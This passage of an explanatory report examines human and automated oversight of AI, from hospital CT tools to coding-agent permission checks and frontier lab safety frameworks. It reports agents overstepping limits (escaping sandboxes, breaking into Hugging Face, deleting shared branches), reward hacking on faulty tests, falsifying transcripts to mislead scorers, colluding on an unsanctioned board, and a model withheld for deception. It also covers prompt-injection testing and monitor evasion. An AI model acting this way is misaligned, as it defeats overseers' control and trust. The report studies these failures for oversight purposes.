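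### Monitoring without reliable outcomes or enough staff

One objection is that many hospitals have neither the outcome data nor the staff for this kind of monitoring. The sepsis studies show that the data problem is real. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so the count left out patients who never received this treatment. An alert could also prompt a clinician to order the culture and antibiotics that later made the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, and write that the broader problem has "no standard solution". They were somewhat reassured because sepsis rates had not changed after the new model arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

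The CT tool has a similar problem. The easiest way to check it is to compare its flags with the radiologists' final reports, but a radiologist influenced by the tool may miss a bleed that the tool missed. The comparison would then count the scan as a success. The Nottingham experiment suggests that these shared errors could be common.

Hospitals can track how often the tool flags a scan without knowing any outcomes, which makes this an easy way to spot a change in patients. In the example of changing patients, the tool flags 18% of scans when prevalence is 10% and about 12% when it is 2%, a drop that a safety officer could notice within weeks. Flag rates are a poor way to discover that the tool is missing more bleeds, because if sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% while prevalence stays at 10%, the share of flagged scans falls only from 18% to 17%.

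A senior radiologist could look for those misses by reading a random sample of unflagged scans without seeing the tool's output or the first report. At a prevalence of 10% and the original sensitivity, 820 of every 1,000 scans are unflagged and ten of those contain a missed bleed, so the radiologist would read about 82 scans to find each miss. Reading mainly scans with borderline scores or from a new scanner would probably find more misses per hour, but would not give a fair estimate of the overall miss rate.

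Hospitals could also share the work. The four health systems in the sepsis study analysed their data separately and pooled their results without exchanging patient records. Several small hospitals could collect 200 bleeds much sooner than one could. But a good average can hide a bad result at one site, so they would still need to compare sites and investigate any that stood out.

Staff are still needed, and regulators are still working out what to expect. In September 2025 the FDA asked for practical advice on measuring how AI devices perform in use, including data sources and triggers for reassessment, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Congress has also told the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee performance after deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service.

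The answers will matter more if the FDA starts to rely on monitoring instead of pre-release evidence. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) discusses an August 2026 FDA paper on medical devices that use generative AI. These devices can produce varied outputs and drift without any deliberate update. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before such a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The monitoring could include repeating standard tests and having clinicians review samples of the output. Lenz, a regulatory consultant, observes that the FDA has suggested this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it. That reluctance seems sensible while many hospitals haven't checked the simpler models they already use.

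## How has oversight changed for AI agents?

Hospitals have time to count a tool's mistakes because a clinician reviews each flag before it affects a patient's care. An AI agent carries out a task itself, in many steps, and a single step can delete files or send private data to a stranger. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on the company's models.

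The usual safeguard has been the permission prompt, a request for the user's approval before the agent takes an action. This puts a human in the loop in the narrow sense. During 2026, automated checks took over many of these approvals, and users now make more of their decisions before the agent starts or after it finishes.

### Too many steps to approve

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Permission prompts are mostly about execution decisions, which users have largely handed over to the agent.

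Some sessions also run for a long time. The median stretch of work before Claude Code stopped was about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user who had to approve every step would have to stay at the screen throughout. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee felt that approval prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

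Even an attentive user may not be able to judge a step by looking at it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Reading a customer list and sending an email are each harmless, but emailing the list to an outsider is not. A command can also hide its effects. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompts gave too little information.

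A safety officer shares the oversight of the CT tool, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that nearly all the oversight of an agent falls on its user. The user must follow the agent's plan, judge each step as an expert would, and foresee its consequences, while also trying to do their own work.

### One clean-up task under three arrangements

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of changes to a project's code, and developers keep some branches on their own computers and share others through a server. The agent listed the shared branches, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. The table shows how this task could go under three arrangements.

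| | A prompt for every action | An automated check | No checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lists the shared branches | The developer approves | The check allows it | The agent goes ahead |
| The agent tries to delete some of them | The developer sees a one-line command and approves or rejects it | The check blocks it, because the request was vague and the deletion is destructive | The agent deletes them |
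| What happens next | If the developer approved out of habit, colleagues may lose work | The agent finds a safer way or asks the developer | The developer may first hear of it from a colleague |

Anthropic calls the middle arrangement auto mode. A second model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands before a potentially risky action takes effect. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which could sway it towards a bad decision, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which could contain instructions planted by an attacker. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flagged. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

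In Anthropic's early tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. It also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

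Anthropic wrote that Claude Code's auto mode would be a clear improvement for people who used no permission checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. The company later reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started with these checks turned off, and that 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

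### Anthropic's August 2026 study

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger study of how carefully people review permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

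Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that the check had allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the check and a tester would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the check stopped alone, because testers blocked only 5% of the commands that the check missed. They blocked about 15% of those it caught.

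Testers also got worse over a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A developer whose own files were at risk might check more carefully. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the experiment doesn't show how the same person would handle different kinds of danger. Because the experiment counted only dangerous commands, a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The earlier figure of 0.4% suggests that auto mode is far from blocking everything, but it came from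 Anthropic's own staff and an older version.

The pattern is similar in everyday use, where Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. The contrast suggests that people engage more with plans than with single commands, although most commands are probably safe, and users may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach.

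Anthropic separately compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. The comparison is observational, and users who work on live systems may be more likely to choose manual approval, which would make that group's work riskier to begin with. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates for ordinary use.

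Anthropic also commissioned tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts, and none succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. Apollo Research tried attacks that covered a broader range of failures. The check missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The independent developer Willison (2026) agreed that constant permission prompts don't keep people safe, but pointed out that the check let through 11% of dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation. Willison also doubted that any such check could stop an agent from downloading a malicious software package listed in a project's instructions for running its tests.

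Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans on 14 August, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers use. That advice is compatible with the experiment if people look properly at a few important commands. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% of those asked about permissions said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. The testers' results are a reason to treat such self-reports with some caution.

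### From approving to interrupting

Before the default changed, users were already moving from approving each step (being "in the loop") to letting the agent run and stepping in when needed (being "on the loop"). Anthropic's February 2026 study found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users. People who let the agent run have to interrupt it when it goes wrong, which those who approve each action rarely need to do.

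Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible but hard to confirm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Neither reason necessarily means the user had noticed a danger. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input, and people who disliked the product probably stopped before reaching 750 sessions.

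Claude Code also stops by itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This form of oversight depends on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, and the study could not establish whether it stopped at the right moments.

Anthropic concluded that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because such rules would slow users down without necessarily improving safety. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Mitchell and colleagues, who are much more critical of current products, also want to save human attention for the actions that need it.

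### What people decide now

If users no longer approve each step, they can still set limits, approve a plan, deal with exceptions and review the result. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study with developers, describes similar kinds of work, and treats the developers' shortcuts in later review as imperfect but necessary. For the branch clean-up, the decisions might look like this:

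| Decision | What the developer does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Allows the agent to delete only local branches | The developer doesn't think to say so |
| Plans | Approves a list of branches to delete | The agent departs from the list |
| Exceptions | Answers when the agent asks about a branch with unfinished work | The developer approves out of habit |
| Finished work | Checks which branches are left | Nobody has a copy of a branch that should have stayed |

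Automated permission checks depend heavily on clearly stated limits. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and two rival agents 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests often left the limits unstated. One asked the agent to delete old experiment files without specifying whose, although the test's answer key allowed only the user's own. The checks approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the answer key, depending on the product. Using a stronger model for the checks did not reliably help.

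For 132 of the 143 actions that went too far, neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained the missing rule. When the researchers stated the limits, the checks' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checks also blocked fewer legitimate actions. The agents then repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, and none tried to exceed them in 384 runs.

The check in Claude Code missed 13 of 24 actions here, a much worse result than in Anthropic's experiment. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands, while these actions were ordinary deletions that broke a rule nobody had mentioned. But Yang and colleagues wrote their statements from the answer key, whereas a real user has to think of the right limits in advance.

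People may also avoid committing themselves when they set rules for an agent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or rejected every action and blocked 60% of the overreaching ones. Another group, which first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data, blocked only 40%.

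The rules let few excessive actions through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. They personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because this group saw fewer prompts than the one that approved everything. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the study did not test this. Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

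The group in Yan's study that had to approve each action did far better than Anthropic's testers, who blocked 13.6%, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Some of the gap may be due to Yan's shorter sessions, with only 18 requests, and clearer prompts, which stated in plain language the money, data or recipient involved.

Software can enforce some boundaries without asking a person for approval. A sandbox, for example, is an isolated space that the agent cannot leave. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The protection depends on somebody configuring the sandbox correctly, and the agent can still stray from its task inside it. One of Salerno's interviewees asked an agent to change one project but gave it access to the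 whole workspace, and it changed other projects too.

Approving a plan gives the user a say over the overall approach. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Claude Code's Plan Mode, in which the user can review and edit all the intended steps before anything happens, and can still intervene later. A plan is only a forecast of what the agent will do, but Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers treated it as a faithful account of the agent's later actions.

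If an agent asks a human only about exceptions, somebody has to decide how often it should ask. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study without human participants, argues that asking more often can make oversight less safe when the reviewer gets tired. As an invented example, suppose an agent takes 200 actions, four of them dangerous. If it asks about only the 20 riskiest, which include three of the dangerous ones, a fresh reviewer who catches 60% of the dangerous actions they see would stop 1.8 on average. If it asks about all 200 and the reviewer's catch rate drops to 10%, they would stop 0.4 on average. Asking about everything would be safer only if the reviewer still caught more than 45%.

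A refusal can also be ambiguous. Another of Salerno's interviewees rejected several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend separate ways to reject a single action and to rule out a whole approach.

Finally, people review the finished work. In the same survey, 74% said they checked the agent's changes themselves, but 42% of those asked about oversight sometimes read only part of the agent's reasoning, or none of it, because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee said that with a three-hour deadline they would read nothing, test the result and release it. Reviewing work afterwards suits code better than sent emails or deleted databases, because developers can usually test and restore code.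 Automated monitors can do some of the checking, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that monitoring frontier models is getting harder.

### Do agents wear down their overseers?

All of these decisions require people who understand the work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people gradually lose that understanding when they use current agents, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to critical judgement, reasoning that people who delegate a task have fewer occasions to look for evidence and weigh alternatives.

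Mitchell and colleagues describe a danger that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers can use people's approvals to train or evaluate the next version of an agent. A tired user may approve whatever comes with a confident, easily skimmed summary. If the developer counts that approval as success, training will favour such summaries, which make the next user less likely to look closely. This is a form of reward hacking that exploits the human reviewer. The loop is a hypothesis, and the paper doesn't show it happening in a particular product.

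Evidence that people lose skill is also incomplete. Much of it comes from uses of AI other than agents, including a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Salerno and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which students with coding agents completed more of their initial tasks but understood the code less well. *Hedwig* (2026), which describes a system that adjusts how often an agent checks in, surveyed 21 experienced users, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code. These findings are reasons for concern, but they don't establish how years of supervising agents affect an expert's skill.

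Some people expect users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it works. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt agents more often, which could support the expectation that users will adapt, but the study did not measure whether those users caught more of the agents' errors.

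The paper groups its remedies into six kinds:

- **Friction at important moments:** users record their own view before seeing the agent's, or verify a consequential step before it goes ahead.
- **Better choice of decisions:** the agent asks only about matters that need human judgement, and presents related changes together.
- **Monitoring of the oversight:** organisations plant known errors, or check whether people approve faster as the work gets harder.
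- **Training and practice:** users regularly do the task without AI and learn to notice when their attention is slipping.
- **Workload:** managers schedule breaks and rotate people between tasks.
- **Roles:** organisations choose competent overseers, reward careful review and keep the job away from anyone who benefits from approval.

Planting errors is probably the easiest of these methods to try, and Anthropic's experiment used essentially the same one. An employer could test its own staff this way and give people a break or retraining when they miss too many errors. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is also workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well on the test instead of reviewing well. Having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's has less support, since the radiologists in Pesapane's study often abandoned a correct reading after seeing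 the AI's.

Most of the remedies also take time, which many users hoped to save. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. A company that adopted agents to get more done may be reluctant to give up some of that gain for breaks, second reviewers and practice without AI. But users' expertise seems to affect the results of the work as well as the oversight. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, 15% of those in which the user appeared to be a novice ended in verified success, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task.

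## What do AI companies oversee before releasing their most capable models?

People who use Claude Code can reject a plan or interrupt a run, but only after Anthropic has decided that the model behind it is fit to release. For their most capable models, AI companies now also make earlier decisions, such as whether to continue a training run or let staff use the model.

One reason is that people use a single model for many different purposes. The CT tool has one purpose, so its developer can list the ways it might fail, and a hospital can find someone competent to check it. A general-purpose model may write a condolence letter for one person, fix software for another and search for security flaws for a third. No company could find a competent reviewer for every use. If the model has a dangerous ability, every customer may get it at once, so the company has to look for it before release.

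Some risks also arise before anyone outside the company can use the model. An agent in training or testing may run code and use tools, and a mistake in setting up its environment may let it reach real systems. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a news report from Japan's 日本時事新聞, gives three reasons OpenAI controls research more strictly than released products. First, the models haven't yet gone through the safety training and reviews that release requires. Second, researchers sometimes run larger setups than customers do, such as 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Third, models in training take huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually.

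The EU's AI Act excludes most research and testing before release, so the companies' own rules matter most during that period.

### Safety frameworks since 2023

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the developer trains it further, uses it or releases it. Under most of these rules, if tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before continuing.

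Anthropic published an early safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The next month, shortly before a British summit on AI safety, OpenAI announced that it was developing a Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, and that month 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of their own.

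The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

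No OpenAI model had reached the Critical threshold until the summer of 2026. On 7 August the company decided that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached that threshold in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

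OpenAI had meanwhile concluded that its framework did not go far enough. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, called for a broader approach to safeguards across all of training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as a rewrite of the whole rulebook. In May, OpenAI (2026) had issued a separate document for regulators, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

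### Four decisions and the evidence for them

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is the fullest description of how one company now makes these decisions. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

The reviews use several kinds of evidence. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a protected computer. Alignment tests check whether it does what its developer intended, such as staying within its permissions. In red teaming, people or other models attack a system to find its weaknesses. The evidence in the table is based on 日本時事新聞's account of OpenAI's document, and the last column lists options a company would typically have.

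| Decision | Evidence | If the evidence is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training | Attempts by strong models to break out of the training environment; alerts from monitors | Pause, repair the environment or start a new run |
| Allow staff use | Alignment tests; tests of how easily monitors can spot misconduct; replays of past coding sessions | Keep the model in the research environment |
| Release | Further capability and alignment tests; red teaming; outside testing; alerts from staff use | Delay release or add safeguards |
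| Restrict or withdraw | Signs of misuse, including patterns across several accounts | Block accounts, limit some abilities to vetted users or take the model offline |

OpenAI's safeguards change from stage to stage. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Staff need the model for real work, so at the next stage OpenAI gives the model access to the internet, internal messages, source code and other systems. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk. It still monitors everything the model does, and when staff use its coding agent, it generally requires an automated check on risky actions, much like auto mode in Claude Code.

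Staff use also tests a model and can reveal problems that short evaluations miss. OpenAI describes a model that could pursue a goal over a long period through repeated attempts. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, which is partly why those limits had worked well enough. The newer model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way to act outside the sandbox.

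### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a developer's argument, based on evidence, that a particular activity is acceptably safe. It has to justify how much safety is enough, which test results don't establish. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model cannot cause serious harm outside the company. The developer could support it with three other claims: the model cannot reach the internet, monitors would notice if it did, and staff could stop it in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge any of them.

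OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

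Safeguards may also fail together. Suppose an agent has to get past two barriers, and each one lets through one attempt in 100. If they fail independently, both fail in one attempt in 10,000. If both depend on the same faulty setting, they fail together in one attempt in 100. Over 1,000 separate attempts, the agent would have about a 10% chance of getting through the independent barriers and would almost certainly get through the barriers that share a setting. A safety case that gives only the strength of each barrier therefore leaves out important information about whether they could fail together.

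### The pause of 20 September to 1 October

An incident in September tested all three supporting claims. While working on a research task, a research model in training exploited a configuration error, gained limited internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

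OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with more work on alignment. It also added two independent layers of protection to block the route that the model had used.

The company has since introduced a central halt system. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system connects to every research job in which a model produces output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The halt works in the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function. If the halt system goes down, the models' output stops too. This design resembles Bainbridge's idea that automatic systems should fail obviously.

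The 35 seconds start only after a person or an automatic rule decides to stop. The table compares the September incident with the targets OpenAI set in August for serious alerts and with the new halt system.

| Step | On 20 September | OpenAI's target or design |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Within 15 minutes | Within 30 minutes of the monitoring system picking up the activity |
| Judgement | A person acknowledged the alert 3 minutes later | Staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
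| Halt | By hand, about two and a half hours later | Within 35 seconds of the decision |

A serious case could therefore run for about an hour under these targets, nearly all of it before anyone uses the halt system. In the most clear-cut case, OpenAI no longer relies on people to decide whether to pause. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that if a frontier model reaches the internet during research, the system now alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically, and people then decide whether it can resume.

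Even in 35 seconds, a large group of agents can do a lot. If each of 10,000 agents took one action every ten seconds, together they would take 35,000 actions before a halt at 35 seconds, and nine million before one at two and a half hours. 日本時事新聞 attributes the delay to stored copies of the permissions that allow models to run, and reports that OpenAI is working to reduce it to zero.

The people on duty in September had enough information to suspect a problem within 18 minutes, but they lacked the first of the four conditions for oversight that Faas and colleagues adopted, a dependable way to stop the run. Control Room addresses that condition, but it can't help when staff wrongly dismiss an alert or when the monitors never flag the behaviour.

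### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

During the same pause, news came out that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

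This is fairly good evidence that alignment tests can change a company's decision. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI accepts that stricter evidence requirements slow its releases. But the case doesn't show that the standard is high enough. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and a model that passes may still have faults the tests don't cover.

Stopping a release is also much easier than reversing one, because customers may depend on the model once it is out, as hospitals did on Epic's sepsis alerts. Instead of stopping a release entirely, a company can restrict access. OpenAI already limits some advanced abilities in cybersecurity and the life sciences to specialists it has vetted.

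### When testing became a source of harm

Testers often have to remove some of a model's protections to find out the most it can do. When a model refuses to attack a computer, testers learn little about how well it could do so if somebody got past the refusal. For this reason, OpenAI ran a set of cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards in July 2026, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The agents in these tests got around the controls that isolated them, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

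OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway.

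The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Many of those that looked for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks, which the test's developers had included by mistake. The agents soon found a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them, so they put a great deal of work into fooling a check that OpenAI had not implemented. The faulty test helped set off this reward hacking by a large group of agents. Its errors contributed to a break-in at another company, whereas the errors that Northcutt and colleagues found in test sets had distorted scores.

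The agents also tried to tamper with the records that an investigator would rely on, which makes those records weaker evidence. They had falsified part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. All of the falsifications that METR saw were small, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, describes them as easy to notice. The agents were mostly trying to mislead the automated scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

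There were signs of trouble before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Greenblatt notes that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. According to 日本時事新聞, a shared service that the agents were misusing failed on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day.

Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored frontier training runs and models that staff used, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor every test that involved tools. In August, it extended monitoring to all such tests of its stronger models. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models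 it intended to release and put its largest planned run on hold.

Other organisations have had similar problems. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that agents behaved in unsanctioned ways during cyber testing and that a human reviewer stopped the most serious attempt. The reviewer acted as an approver should at a decision point, before the system had reached any user. Reviewers can't check every action of thousands of agents, so this kind of protection probably depends on tests small enough, or monitors selective enough, for a person to see the actions that matter.

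### How far outside investigators could look

METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000, but took no payment for its investigation. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, far more than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

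OpenAI limited both the questions METR examined and what it could publish. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report notes otherwise. The agreement covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and cooperated. It did not cover whether the safeguards had worked, how far the break-in extended or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would be effective, which are the questions that matter most for deciding whether to resume testing.

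Investigators also depend on good relations with the companies, and a harsh report could discourage other developers from inviting them in. METR writes that this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. Some critics objected that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. They wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence closer to that of the US agency that investigates air crashes.

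METR itself has called for more thorough investigations. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to trace misbehaviour to its root causes, including particular training runs, and to judge whether a developer's remedies would address them. A full investigation could take weeks or months and would need extensive access to the company.

In November, OpenAI took a step towards this. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors can now examine safeguards, which METR's August agreement excluded, but they work there at OpenAI's invitation.

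### What state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have turned parts of the voluntary system into legal duties. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, describes the duties in California and New York. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers Illinois's audits, and CPO Magazine gives the state's reporting deadline.

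| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From the start of 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Notable addition | Protection for whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

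California's law also covers the period before release. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Whistleblower protection also helps with oversight in this period, because employees may be the only people who know what happened in a training run.

Reporting deadlines could make a real difference. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got past the restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal in June, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. OpenAI has since set its own disclosure rules, which let any employee propose an incident for publication and leave the Safety Advisory Group to settle disagreements. A legal deadline depends less on that group's judgement, although a company still has to notice an incident and recognise that the law covers it.

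Audits may be the strongest of these duties, because an outsider will regularly examine what the company did. But an auditor may find that a company fully complied with its own framework even if the company wrote a weak threshold into it.

A state can also sue. According to EconoTimes, California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped from test environments, and asked the court to require safeguards. A court could impose conditions that the company would not have chosen, but only after the harm that led to the case.

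### Should companies set their own thresholds?

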